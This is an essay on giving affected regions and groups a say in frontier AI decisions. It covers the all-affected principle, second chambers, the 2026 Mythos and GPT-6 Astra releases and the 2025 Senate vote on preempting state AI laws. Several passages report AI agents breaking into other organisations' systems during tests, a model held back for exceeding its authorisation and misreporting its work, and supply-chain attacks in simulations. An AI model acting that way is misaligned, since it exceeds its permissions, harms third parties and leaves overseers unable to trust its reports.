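# Giving affected regions a say in frontier AI decisions: second chambers, territorial representation and intergovernmental bodies

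## Who is affected by frontier AI and what it means to have a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that people build on them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that only a small number of firms make such models. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that these firms largely decide for themselves what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Those decisions also affect many people who own no shares in the companies and in many cases cannot vote in the countries that regulate them. These people are the affected public. Second chambers of parliament, organisations of states and bodies that represent territories already give distant or outnumbered people some say in other matters, and each might do so for AI.

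"A say in AI" is a loose phrase because it covers at least four decisions, made by different people. One is whether to train a model, that is, to run the long computation in which it acquires its abilities from data. Whoever starts a training run helps determine which abilities will exist, and companies usually make that choice internally.

Release comes later and is one form of deployment. A deployment decision determines whether, when, where, to whom and with what safeguards a model becomes available, including inside the company. Some releases cannot be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can run a copy, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor.

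Legislators and regulators write the rules on how AI is used. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes levels of democratic control over AI, gives as examples limits on relationships between people and AI systems and rules on whether AI agents may replace human workers. It lists these separately from companies' decisions, such as the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

Local officials matter most in deciding where to put data centres, the buildings full of computers on which models train and run. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) gives an example in which the officials who control zoning and utilities have to weigh jobs and tax revenue against harm to nearby communities, under time pressure. People who live near a data centre therefore tend to have some influence over the building but none over the models that run there.

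### The all-affected principle

Claims to a say usually start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl had doubts almost at once. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections because of what American politics did to his country, and Dahl could not quite dismiss the remark.

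A rival principle would give a say only to the people whom a law binds. It could exclude people abroad, whom a company's AI release may harm but does not bind. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius also doubts that this principle is clearer about who gets a say, although it appears to be. For example, South African law binds a Swede who has never left Sweden, in the sense that South Africa could prosecute her if she went there and broke it.

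The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, an article of 2007, followed the all-affected principle to its end. His argument, much of which Lagerspetz (2015) retraces in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, runs roughly like this:

1. A group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who votes on that question, and so on without end.
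2. The electorate therefore needs some basis other than a vote. The best one is interests: people should have a say in a decision because it affects their interests.
3. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody could know the electorate until the vote was over.
4. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect.
5. Almost any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone.

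Goodin's argument depends mainly on counting everyone a decision might affect, rather than only those it does affect. Suppose a company will build a data centre in one of two towns, and the residents are to choose which. If only people the decision actually affects may vote, then only residents of the chosen town may vote, but no one knows which town that is until the vote is over. Surely both towns should vote. But once possible effects count, it is hard to limit who gets a vote, and Goodin does not try. He concludes that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". He grants that nobody could run such a system and asks which feasible arrangement would come closest.

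*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" wording against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent. Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it ruins the principle. Theorists adopted the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version draws none. Getting "as close as possible" to a vote by all of humanity does not help much either. If all of humanity cannot vote on something, it does not follow that a nation should vote on it rather than a village, since the reasons that ruled out the world may also rule out the nation.

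A say could be limited to people who are seriously affected. Arrhenius refers to people whom a decision "relevantly" affects, and he wants an index of the effects that count, similar to the measures of welfare that philosophers already debate. Disgust at a neighbour's choice of reading would not count. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, would give people a say in organisations whose actions "regularly or deeply" affect their interests. He also extends the principle to private corporations and foreign governments. Dahl's wording does not include this extension, which is needed to apply the principle to AI companies.

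A threshold of this sort narrows the electorate in a zoning dispute, but it may not narrow it much for a frontier release. If a model carries even a small chance of grave harm to everyone, and that chance counts as a serious effect, then everyone qualifies and the electorate is again the whole world. Arrhenius only sketches his index, and who qualifies would depend heavily on how it treated such risks.

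The alternative is to let everyone in but weight the say by the stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's share of the vote on a decision should be proportional to how much it affects her compared with everyone else. As a formula:

share of the vote = own stake ÷ sum of all stakes

They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who do not. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everybody loses the proposal they cared about most. If votes are instead weighted by stake, with the large stake set at 5 and the small ones at 1 each, the person most concerned holds 5/7 of the vote, about 71 per cent, and all three proposals pass. These figures are invented, but the result is the same whenever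 the large stake exceeds the two small ones combined.

One objection to giving people influence in proportion to their stakes is that the rich have stakes everywhere. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give each person the same total voting power to spread across the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that a billionaire's interest in one investment among many can be weaker than that of a few poor people who stand to lose a place on which their way of life depends. They concede that some rich people would still end up with more influence. History supports Lagerspetz on this point. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave a voter between 1 and 100 votes according to the taxes he paid, and unequal stakes were part of the justification for such systems.

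His deeper objection seems to me the harder one to answer, and it applies to AI with unusual force.

To weight people's say by their stake, they must first agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how large the effects are and what a fair balance would be. Ordinary politics consists largely of disagreement about those things, and with frontier AI, people dispute the size of the effects too. Weighting by stake looks workable for a reservoir or a power line, but it is very hard to imagine for the release of a model.

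*Defining the demos* (2012) shifts the focus from who decides to what anyone may do. For example, a ban on a dangerous use of AI protects people in other countries without giving them a vote, but someone still has to write the ban.

Despite his criticism, Lagerspetz accepts a weaker claim, that anyone whose life a decision significantly affects has a prima facie right to a hearing. This right includes learning of the decision, responding to it, complaining or appealing, and sometimes demanding that the decision-makers reconsider. It does not require a fixed electorate or equal votes. It also suits companies, since firms, hospitals and universities often hear from the people they affect through group representatives and seldom through a ballot.

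### Affected regions and affected groups

Most public institutions give people a say according to where they live. An affected region is a territory whose residents bear the effects of a decision, while an affected group is everyone who bears them, wherever they live. In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin explains why regions so often stand in for groups. Neighbours tend to deal with each other more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty than strangers do. Goodin argues that these dealings are what matter morally and that living nearby was only ever a proxy for them. He thinks it has become a poor proxy now that states and businesses affect so many people far away.

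Sometimes the people a decision affects can be identified by where they live, but a national border divides them. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden's parliament controlled the choice of site, while the Danes had hardly any say, although their whole capital lay within 40 kilometres. Location does not, however, identify the people whom *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) wants to include, such as cancer patients assessed by a diagnostic algorithm or prisoners awaiting trial whose likelihood of offending a program predicts.

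Harms from AI can be concentrated in one place or spread thinly across many people. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes communities near data centres that face higher utility costs and water stress. To use invented figures, suppose one such centre adds 500 dollars a year to the bills of 10,000 households. The total is 5 million dollars, and residents will fill a town hall meeting. Now suppose a new model makes online fraud cheaper and costs 100 million people 10 dollars a year each. The total is a billion dollars, 200 times as much, but hardly anyone has a reason to attend a meeting. A region's representative will notice the higher bills, but the fraud gives no region much more cause to complain than any other.

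A region can also be too large to give affected people a real say. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people but is put to a vote that includes a million others. Goodin thinks this is harmless because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that real people vote on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices, so the million can decide the outcome for the thousand. The village beside a data centre may be outvoted in this way within its own province.

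There is still a practical case for organising public engagement by place. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue that local bodies know the setting and can earn trust, whereas global institutions mostly issue principles they cannot enforce. They cite a global citizens' assembly on climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements and, they say, had no concrete effect that is easy to name. Verhulst and Chwalisz both lead organisations that promote local engagement, and one disappointing assembly is weak evidence against global ones. Their point about enforcement is stronger, because people affected by AI gain very little from being heard by a body with no power.

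### Degrees of influence and accountability

*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the democratisation of AI governance as spreading influence over decisions to a wider community, including affected populations. How much influence they have is a separate question, and it helps to think of the possible levels as a ladder.

| Rung | What the affected public can do | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn of the decision and the reasons for it | A water company posts a notice before it digs up a street |
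| Consultation | Give a view that the decision-maker must hear but may ignore | A council holds a hearing on a new bus route |
| Delay | Hold the decision up for a time (a suspensive veto) | A neighbour's appeal halts building work until a tribunal meets |
| Veto | Stop the decision | One co-owner refuses to sign, and the house stays unsold |
| Joint decision | Shape the decision, which needs the consent of both sides | Two towns that share a reservoir write its rules together |

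The order is only rough. IHRB reports that communities near data centres are often consulted but rarely feel heard, which leaves them little better off than if they had only been notified. A short delay before a company publishes a model's weights may be worth more than years of consultation afterwards, since nobody can recall the weights. The value of a veto depends on what happens if the body takes no decision. Where no rules on AI exist, vetoing new rules leaves companies free to release what they like, whereas a veto over releases can stop them. Each extra veto also tends to slow decisions, a drawback that political scientists study under the heading of "veto players", the actors whose consent a change requires.

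Influencing a decision before it is made differs from holding the decision-maker accountable for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the same three parts and counts rewards as well as penalties among the consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has given an explanation. If a parliamentary committee questions its executives and finds the report inadequate, there is also a judgement. But if nobody can then fine the company, restrict its product or penalise it in some other way, the possibility of consequences is missing.

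A body can have influence without accountability, or the reverse. A town may be able to veto a data centre without having to explain itself to the next valley, and a court may punish a company for a release that the affected public had no power to stop. Representatives also have to answer to someone. For Lagerspetz, representation is a form of participation only where the people represented can authorise whoever speaks for them. An appointed guardian of their interests might improve the decision without giving them a say in it.

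### Three families of institution

A second chamber is the house of a two-house legislature that reviews, delays or blocks what the first house passes. Many second chambers, including the US Senate and Germany's Bundesrat, represent territories, which helps protect less populous places from being outvoted by more populous ones. This usually leads to malapportionment, a mismatch between a territory's share of the seats and its share of the population. The constitution sets each state's voting weight, which stays the same however much a decision affects that state. People therefore have neither equal votes nor votes in proportion to their stake. Second chambers act mainly on legislation, so they can directly shape rules on how AI is used, but can influence its training or release only where a law covers those stages.

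Territorial bodies are the governments and councils of particular places, such as states within a federation, regions, municipalities and Indigenous authorities. Where they control land, water or electricity, they can have a veto over where a data centre is built. They usually have much less control over the training and release of AI models. Some can pass their own AI laws, but a national legislature may be able to override those laws (preemption).

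In an intergovernmental body the members are states, and their governments speak for them. Such a body can include both sides of a border, whereas no Swedish institution included the Danes near Barsebäck. It may give each state one vote, require a qualified majority (a threshold above half), or weight votes by population or money. Many states are left out, however. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Even if every state took part, only governments would have seats, so a province that disagreed with its national government would have to rely on that government to make its case.

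## How companies and governments decided on recent frontier releases

In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each had to decide how to release a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model can help people who repair software as well as those who attack it. The worst cases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's risks, include damage to critical infrastructure and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Such disasters would affect people in nearly every country. No second chamber, territorial body or organisation of states voted on either release.

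### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. The software developer Willison (2026) relayed the company's reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered its cybersecurity abilities so strong that the software industry needed time to prepare. The company had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

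Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that there were nearly 50 partners in total at the start and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

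For everyone else, Anthropic published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Information is the lowest rung on the ladder of influence, and the card came out at the same time as the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets standing rules for dangerous abilities, but the company writes that policy and can change it.

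InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread that asked whether the talk about Mythos was hype or marketing. Commenters recalled GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI had announced but held back over safety concerns. A Reddit thread is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. However, the commenters could not test the claim themselves, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected outsiders.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

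OpenAI's decision has a longer public record. The company works under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if, roughly, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no person guiding it, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI may still release a model rated Critical, but the framework requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

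OpenAI was already worried that summer because some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was then the first step towards release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describe the later steps.

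| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced, a day after reaching the conclusion, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. |
| 18 August | Explained that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra had made better safeguards more urgent. |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back for longer than the rest. |
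| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. |
| 3 September | Published the system card and began the rollout with a limited set of organisations. Paying users and outside developers were to follow within days. |

The sequence took 27 days, with only two days between the Critical rating and the start of the rollout. When OpenAI announced the rating, it had already concluded that release was acceptable. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also declined to say when the model would come out. A foreign parliament that wanted to object on 1 September would have had two days before the rollout began, and could not have known how long it had.

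According to the system card, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary because the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep the full report from the public, but it does not explain why no outside body with security clearance had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient.

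Outsiders did test the model. The non-profit SecureBio examined its biological abilities, the security company Irregular examined its cyber abilities, and four private firms tried to get round its safeguards. The one government body named in the card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four tests of how well people can follow and monitor Astra's reasoning. AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, and it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

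On 7 August OpenAI had promised to work with "relevant government agencies", without naming any. That announcement, the one of 1 September and the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the release do not name any government that had asked for access or information, or describe an answer to one. If governments did make such requests, the people they acted for could not learn the outcome from OpenAI's announcements.

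Much of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, welcomed the result of one evaluation of Astra but objected that the company deploying the model had also designed, run and reported the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task would target systems outside its assignment. It reported that Astra never did, and gave a rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, of 56 per cent on 1 September and 48 per cent two days later. OpenAI may have counted different things each time, and Astra did better by either figure, but readers cannot verify either one.

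More evidence reached the public after the rollout had begun. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the system card's section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 29 September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported AISI results in which the model had attacked simulated software projects, though no real ones. OpenAI may have seen some of these results earlier, but others could not use them to argue about the release until 26 days after it.

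OpenAI gave access to Astra in tiers. The generally available version can review code and repair flaws, but it refuses more advanced security work. OpenAI first made those advanced capabilities available to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through Daybreak, a programme to which organisations can apply. The system card also mentions extra steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions". OpenAI thus decided how far residents of a given country could use the model's defensive abilities, which is the sort of choice that states usually make through export controls.

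### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization", or with how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed incidents in which models under test got into other organisations' systems, including, in OpenAI's case, Australian government websites.

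Shelving a model is about as cautious as a company can be, and people who fear these systems had reason to welcome it. But nobody outside OpenAI voted for it, and the affected public could not have demanded it and had no part in deciding what would end it. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that paying users and outside developers got it on the same day, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gone to a limited set of organisations first. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents it as its new frontier model, at a lower cost.

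Bloomberg adds that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers. The timing shows the commercial pressure that a voluntary pause has to withstand, but it does not prove that competition cut this one short, and OpenAI had spent nearly two months on the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's findings again appeared late, with *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) published on 1 December, two weeks after the newer model. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so its results describe what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

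### Government testing as a form of influence

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and CAISI can test in classified settings.

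This is more than the public gets, because the testers see a model while the company can still change its plans. They can warn the company, and it may well listen. However, the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. On the ladder, this kind of testing falls somewhere between information and consultation. Release is also the default, so the company can go ahead if the testers run out of time or don't voice their doubts.

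The US government has more influence over AI companies than its formal powers suggest, because it can hurt them in other ways. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". A developer has to take a warning from Washington more seriously than one from a government that buys little from it and has no power over its business.

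CAISI's own position is weak, though. Its previous director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. Some weeks after the May agreements, President Trump signed an executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed people, reports that officials then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally. If the account is right, the US government could still see how unreleased models performed in the centre's tests, but the American public and every foreign government lost access to the results.

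The same order might also give the government more power over releases. According to reports in May, the administration was considering a mandatory review before release, prompted by Mythos. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that the order's process could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials judged a model risky and delayed it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous process could hold back innovation. A power to delay releases would move the United States up a rung on the ladder. It would still give people in Kenya or Peru no say, because the officials who held it would answer to the US president and look for threats to the United States.

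The UK has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because AISI is part of a government department in London. The European Commission has its own legal powers over models in the EU market. Most other governments depend on what the developers and these few testers choose to publish.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls and an outside auditor.

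An outside auditor who can inspect a company's records and question its staff provides the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability but not the consequences, because no law makes a company act on the auditor's findings. An audit also measures conduct against rules, and the companies write most of those rules themselves. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required for a Critical model, and its leadership judged them sufficient. An auditor examining the release might have disputed that judgement, but could equally have found that OpenAI had followed its framework, and people abroad would still have had no say in whether such a model should be released at all.

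### The case for deciding quickly, and the people left out

The companies have a good argument for restricting access quickly. The flaws that Mythos found were already in the world's software, and other developers would probably soon have models that could find them too. Restricting access gave the people who maintain that software a head start, and negotiating over the list of partners would have delayed repairs. Wide consultation might also have spread knowledge of the flaws before anyone had fixed them. A company can easily relax a restriction, as Anthropic did when it invited another 150 organisations, but it can't undo an attack that a hasty release made possible. Willison, who had no part in the decision, thought the restriction necessary.

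But this argument supports restricting access quickly much better than it supports a quick general release. OpenAI could say that defenders needed Astra, and the launch version did help them review and repair code. But it refused the more advanced defensive tasks, which OpenAI left for later. If the aim was defence, OpenAI could have kept the model limited to vetted defenders for another month before opening it to ordinary subscribers. The Mythos release shows that a developer can do this.

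People outside the chosen group faced the same risks as those inside it but had no say in who got access first. They can still benefit from fixes to common software that somebody maintains. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lima can install the fix, although it never had access to Mythos. Such fixes do little for a regional water company using a control program it commissioned fifteen years ago, or for an office where nobody installs updates, so a head start for large American firms helps these places least.

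Such people could have had a say without seeing any of the flaws. They might have told Anthropic which kinds of organisation to include first, how long the restriction should last, or how much warning a small utility needs before a model like this goes on general sale. OpenAI lets organisations apply for access to Astra's advanced functions, but it sets the terms beforehand and can refuse applicants.

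## The US Senate and the attempts to override state AI laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, but several states had passed AI laws. Since 2025, the White House, much of the technology industry and members of both parties in Congress have tried to preempt (override) some of those laws. The US Senate, a second chamber that represents the states, has been central to the dispute.

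### How the Senate represents the states

Each of the 50 states elects two senators by popular vote, whatever its population, while seats in the House of Representatives are allocated by population. A bill must pass both chambers. A simple majority of senators can pass it, but for most bills 60 of the 100 senators must first vote to end debate, as Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* explains. Any 41 senators can therefore block such a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster.

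Budget bills can avoid the filibuster through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority at every stage. To stop parties from using reconciliation for everything, the Senate has the Byrd rule, which Brookings' *What is reconciliation in Congress* describes as a limit on "extraneous" provisions. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, advises on whether a provision has enough to do with the budget.

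The 60-vote threshold gives small states a lot of potential power. The table uses Census Bureau estimates for July 2025, which the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026) publishes for every state.

| States | Senators | Population | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 smallest (enough to block most bills) | 42 | 38.3 million | 11.2% |
| 26 smallest (enough for a simple majority) | 52 | 59.6 million | 17.5% |
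| 9 largest | 18 | 174.7 million | 51.1% |
| California | 2 | 39.4 million | 11.5% |
| Wyoming | 2 | 0.6 million | 0.2% |

The 21 least populous states together have fewer people than California, but their 42 senators are one more than the number needed to block a bill by filibuster. California has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming, yet each state has two senators. The District of Columbia has none, although more people live there than in Wyoming or Vermont.

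The 11.2 per cent figure is a theoretical minimum, because small states don't vote together. Vermont and Hawaii usually side with the Democrats, and Wyoming and Idaho with the Republicans. Whether malapportionment has affected AI policy depends on which senators voted each way.

### The ten-year ban of 2025

At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

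House Republicans then put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted* quotes the main clause, under which no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered existing laws as well as future ones. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties and passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

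The House put the ban in a budget bill so that it would need 51 votes in the Senate instead of 60. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* notes that the House tried to link the ban to the budget by pairing it with $500 million for AI in federal computer systems.

Cruz made the ban a funding condition to satisfy the Byrd rule. A state that wanted additional federal broadband grants would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The parliamentarian approved the text, which now called the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). The two sides disagreed about how much a state would risk by keeping its laws. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a Senate version under which such a state would have lost only its access to a new $500 million AI fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington,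 the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban. It would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws, including child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Critics objected that states still could not enforce AI rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

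Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday 30 June. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she argued that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and artists, and that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own. That night she and Cantwell introduced an amendment to remove the whole provision.

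On 1 July, 40 days after the House vote, the Senate struck the ban from the bill by 99 to 1. The vote came after four in the morning, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

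### Why the ban failed

Much of the 99 to 1 majority for striking the ban probably formed only once the ban was certain to lose. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat voted to strike, so four Republican votes were enough. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reports that Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had banded together against the original proposal. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists a fourth Republican, Susan Collins of Maine, among the amendment's sponsors.

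Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. He had an interest in blaming her, but Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also thought until a few hours before the vote that it might survive.

Some evidence suggests that territorial representation mattered. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republican opponents felt their states already had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Blackburn told the Senate that the states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act. Nashville's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, and Blackburn, elected by the whole of Tennessee, had good reason to defend it.

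Malapportionment, by contrast, had no visible effect. Tennessee and Washington, whose senators led the amendment, both have more people than the average state. With 99 votes against it, the ban would also have failed in a chamber with seats in proportion to population. The filibuster did not protect the state laws either, because the ban's sponsors had chosen a bill that could not be filibustered.

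House members cast their final vote on a budget bill that included the ban, while senators could vote on the ban alone. The House might also have struck the ban if its members had voted on it separately, so its approval is not good evidence that a chamber of states protects state laws better than a chamber of districts.

State officials put heavy pressure on both chambers. Inside Privacy counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Senators answer to voters, not to state governments, so these officials could only lobby. But Republican senators could not easily dismiss a letter from most of the Republican governors as a partisan attack, especially when its organiser, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary. Attorneys general also worked directly with Blackburn and Cantwell, the two senators who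 later led the amendment. The senators held a joint event with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington on 18 June, according to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Child-safety groups mattered most at the end. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The Cruz compromise exempted child-safety laws, but Blackburn still cited protecting children as a main reason for abandoning it. She may have had other reasons, but the ones she gave publicly match what the campaigners had asked for.

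Budget procedure both helped and hurt the ban. The sponsors needed only 51 votes, and the parliamentarian's approval means that the Byrd rule did not block the ban. But to satisfy the rule, Cruz had tied the ban to broadband money, which gave senators a second reason to oppose it. Opponents could also force a separate vote on the ban during the budget bill's long amendment session. Without that vote, the pressure from state officials and campaigners might have achieved much less.

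### What the state frontier laws require

The 2025 ban would have covered almost any state law about AI. Later proposals focus on rules for the companies that build the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed such rules.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published safety plan but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The House draft of June 2026 would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence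 Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), by lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, observes that the draft's rules for developers appear to draw on those three laws.

The laws in California and New York mainly inform the public, but they also provide some accountability, because the state can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish or report. They do not let the state approve or forbid a model's release. Preemption would remove the duties to publish and report, along with the penalties, unless federal law replaced them. It would also stop the states from passing stricter laws later.

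If Congress overrode California's law, people outside the state would lose something too. A Californian court can't help a hospital in Lima, but people in Lima can read the safety plans that the law requires companies to publish. They had no part in passing the law and could do nothing to save it.

### Executive action after the Senate vote

House Republicans considered a second attempt to override state AI laws in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, but gave it up before any Senate vote. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, had called the idea controversial and said that the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". The House's decision was apparently influenced by the expectation that senators would probably object, even though the White House was pressing for a national standard.

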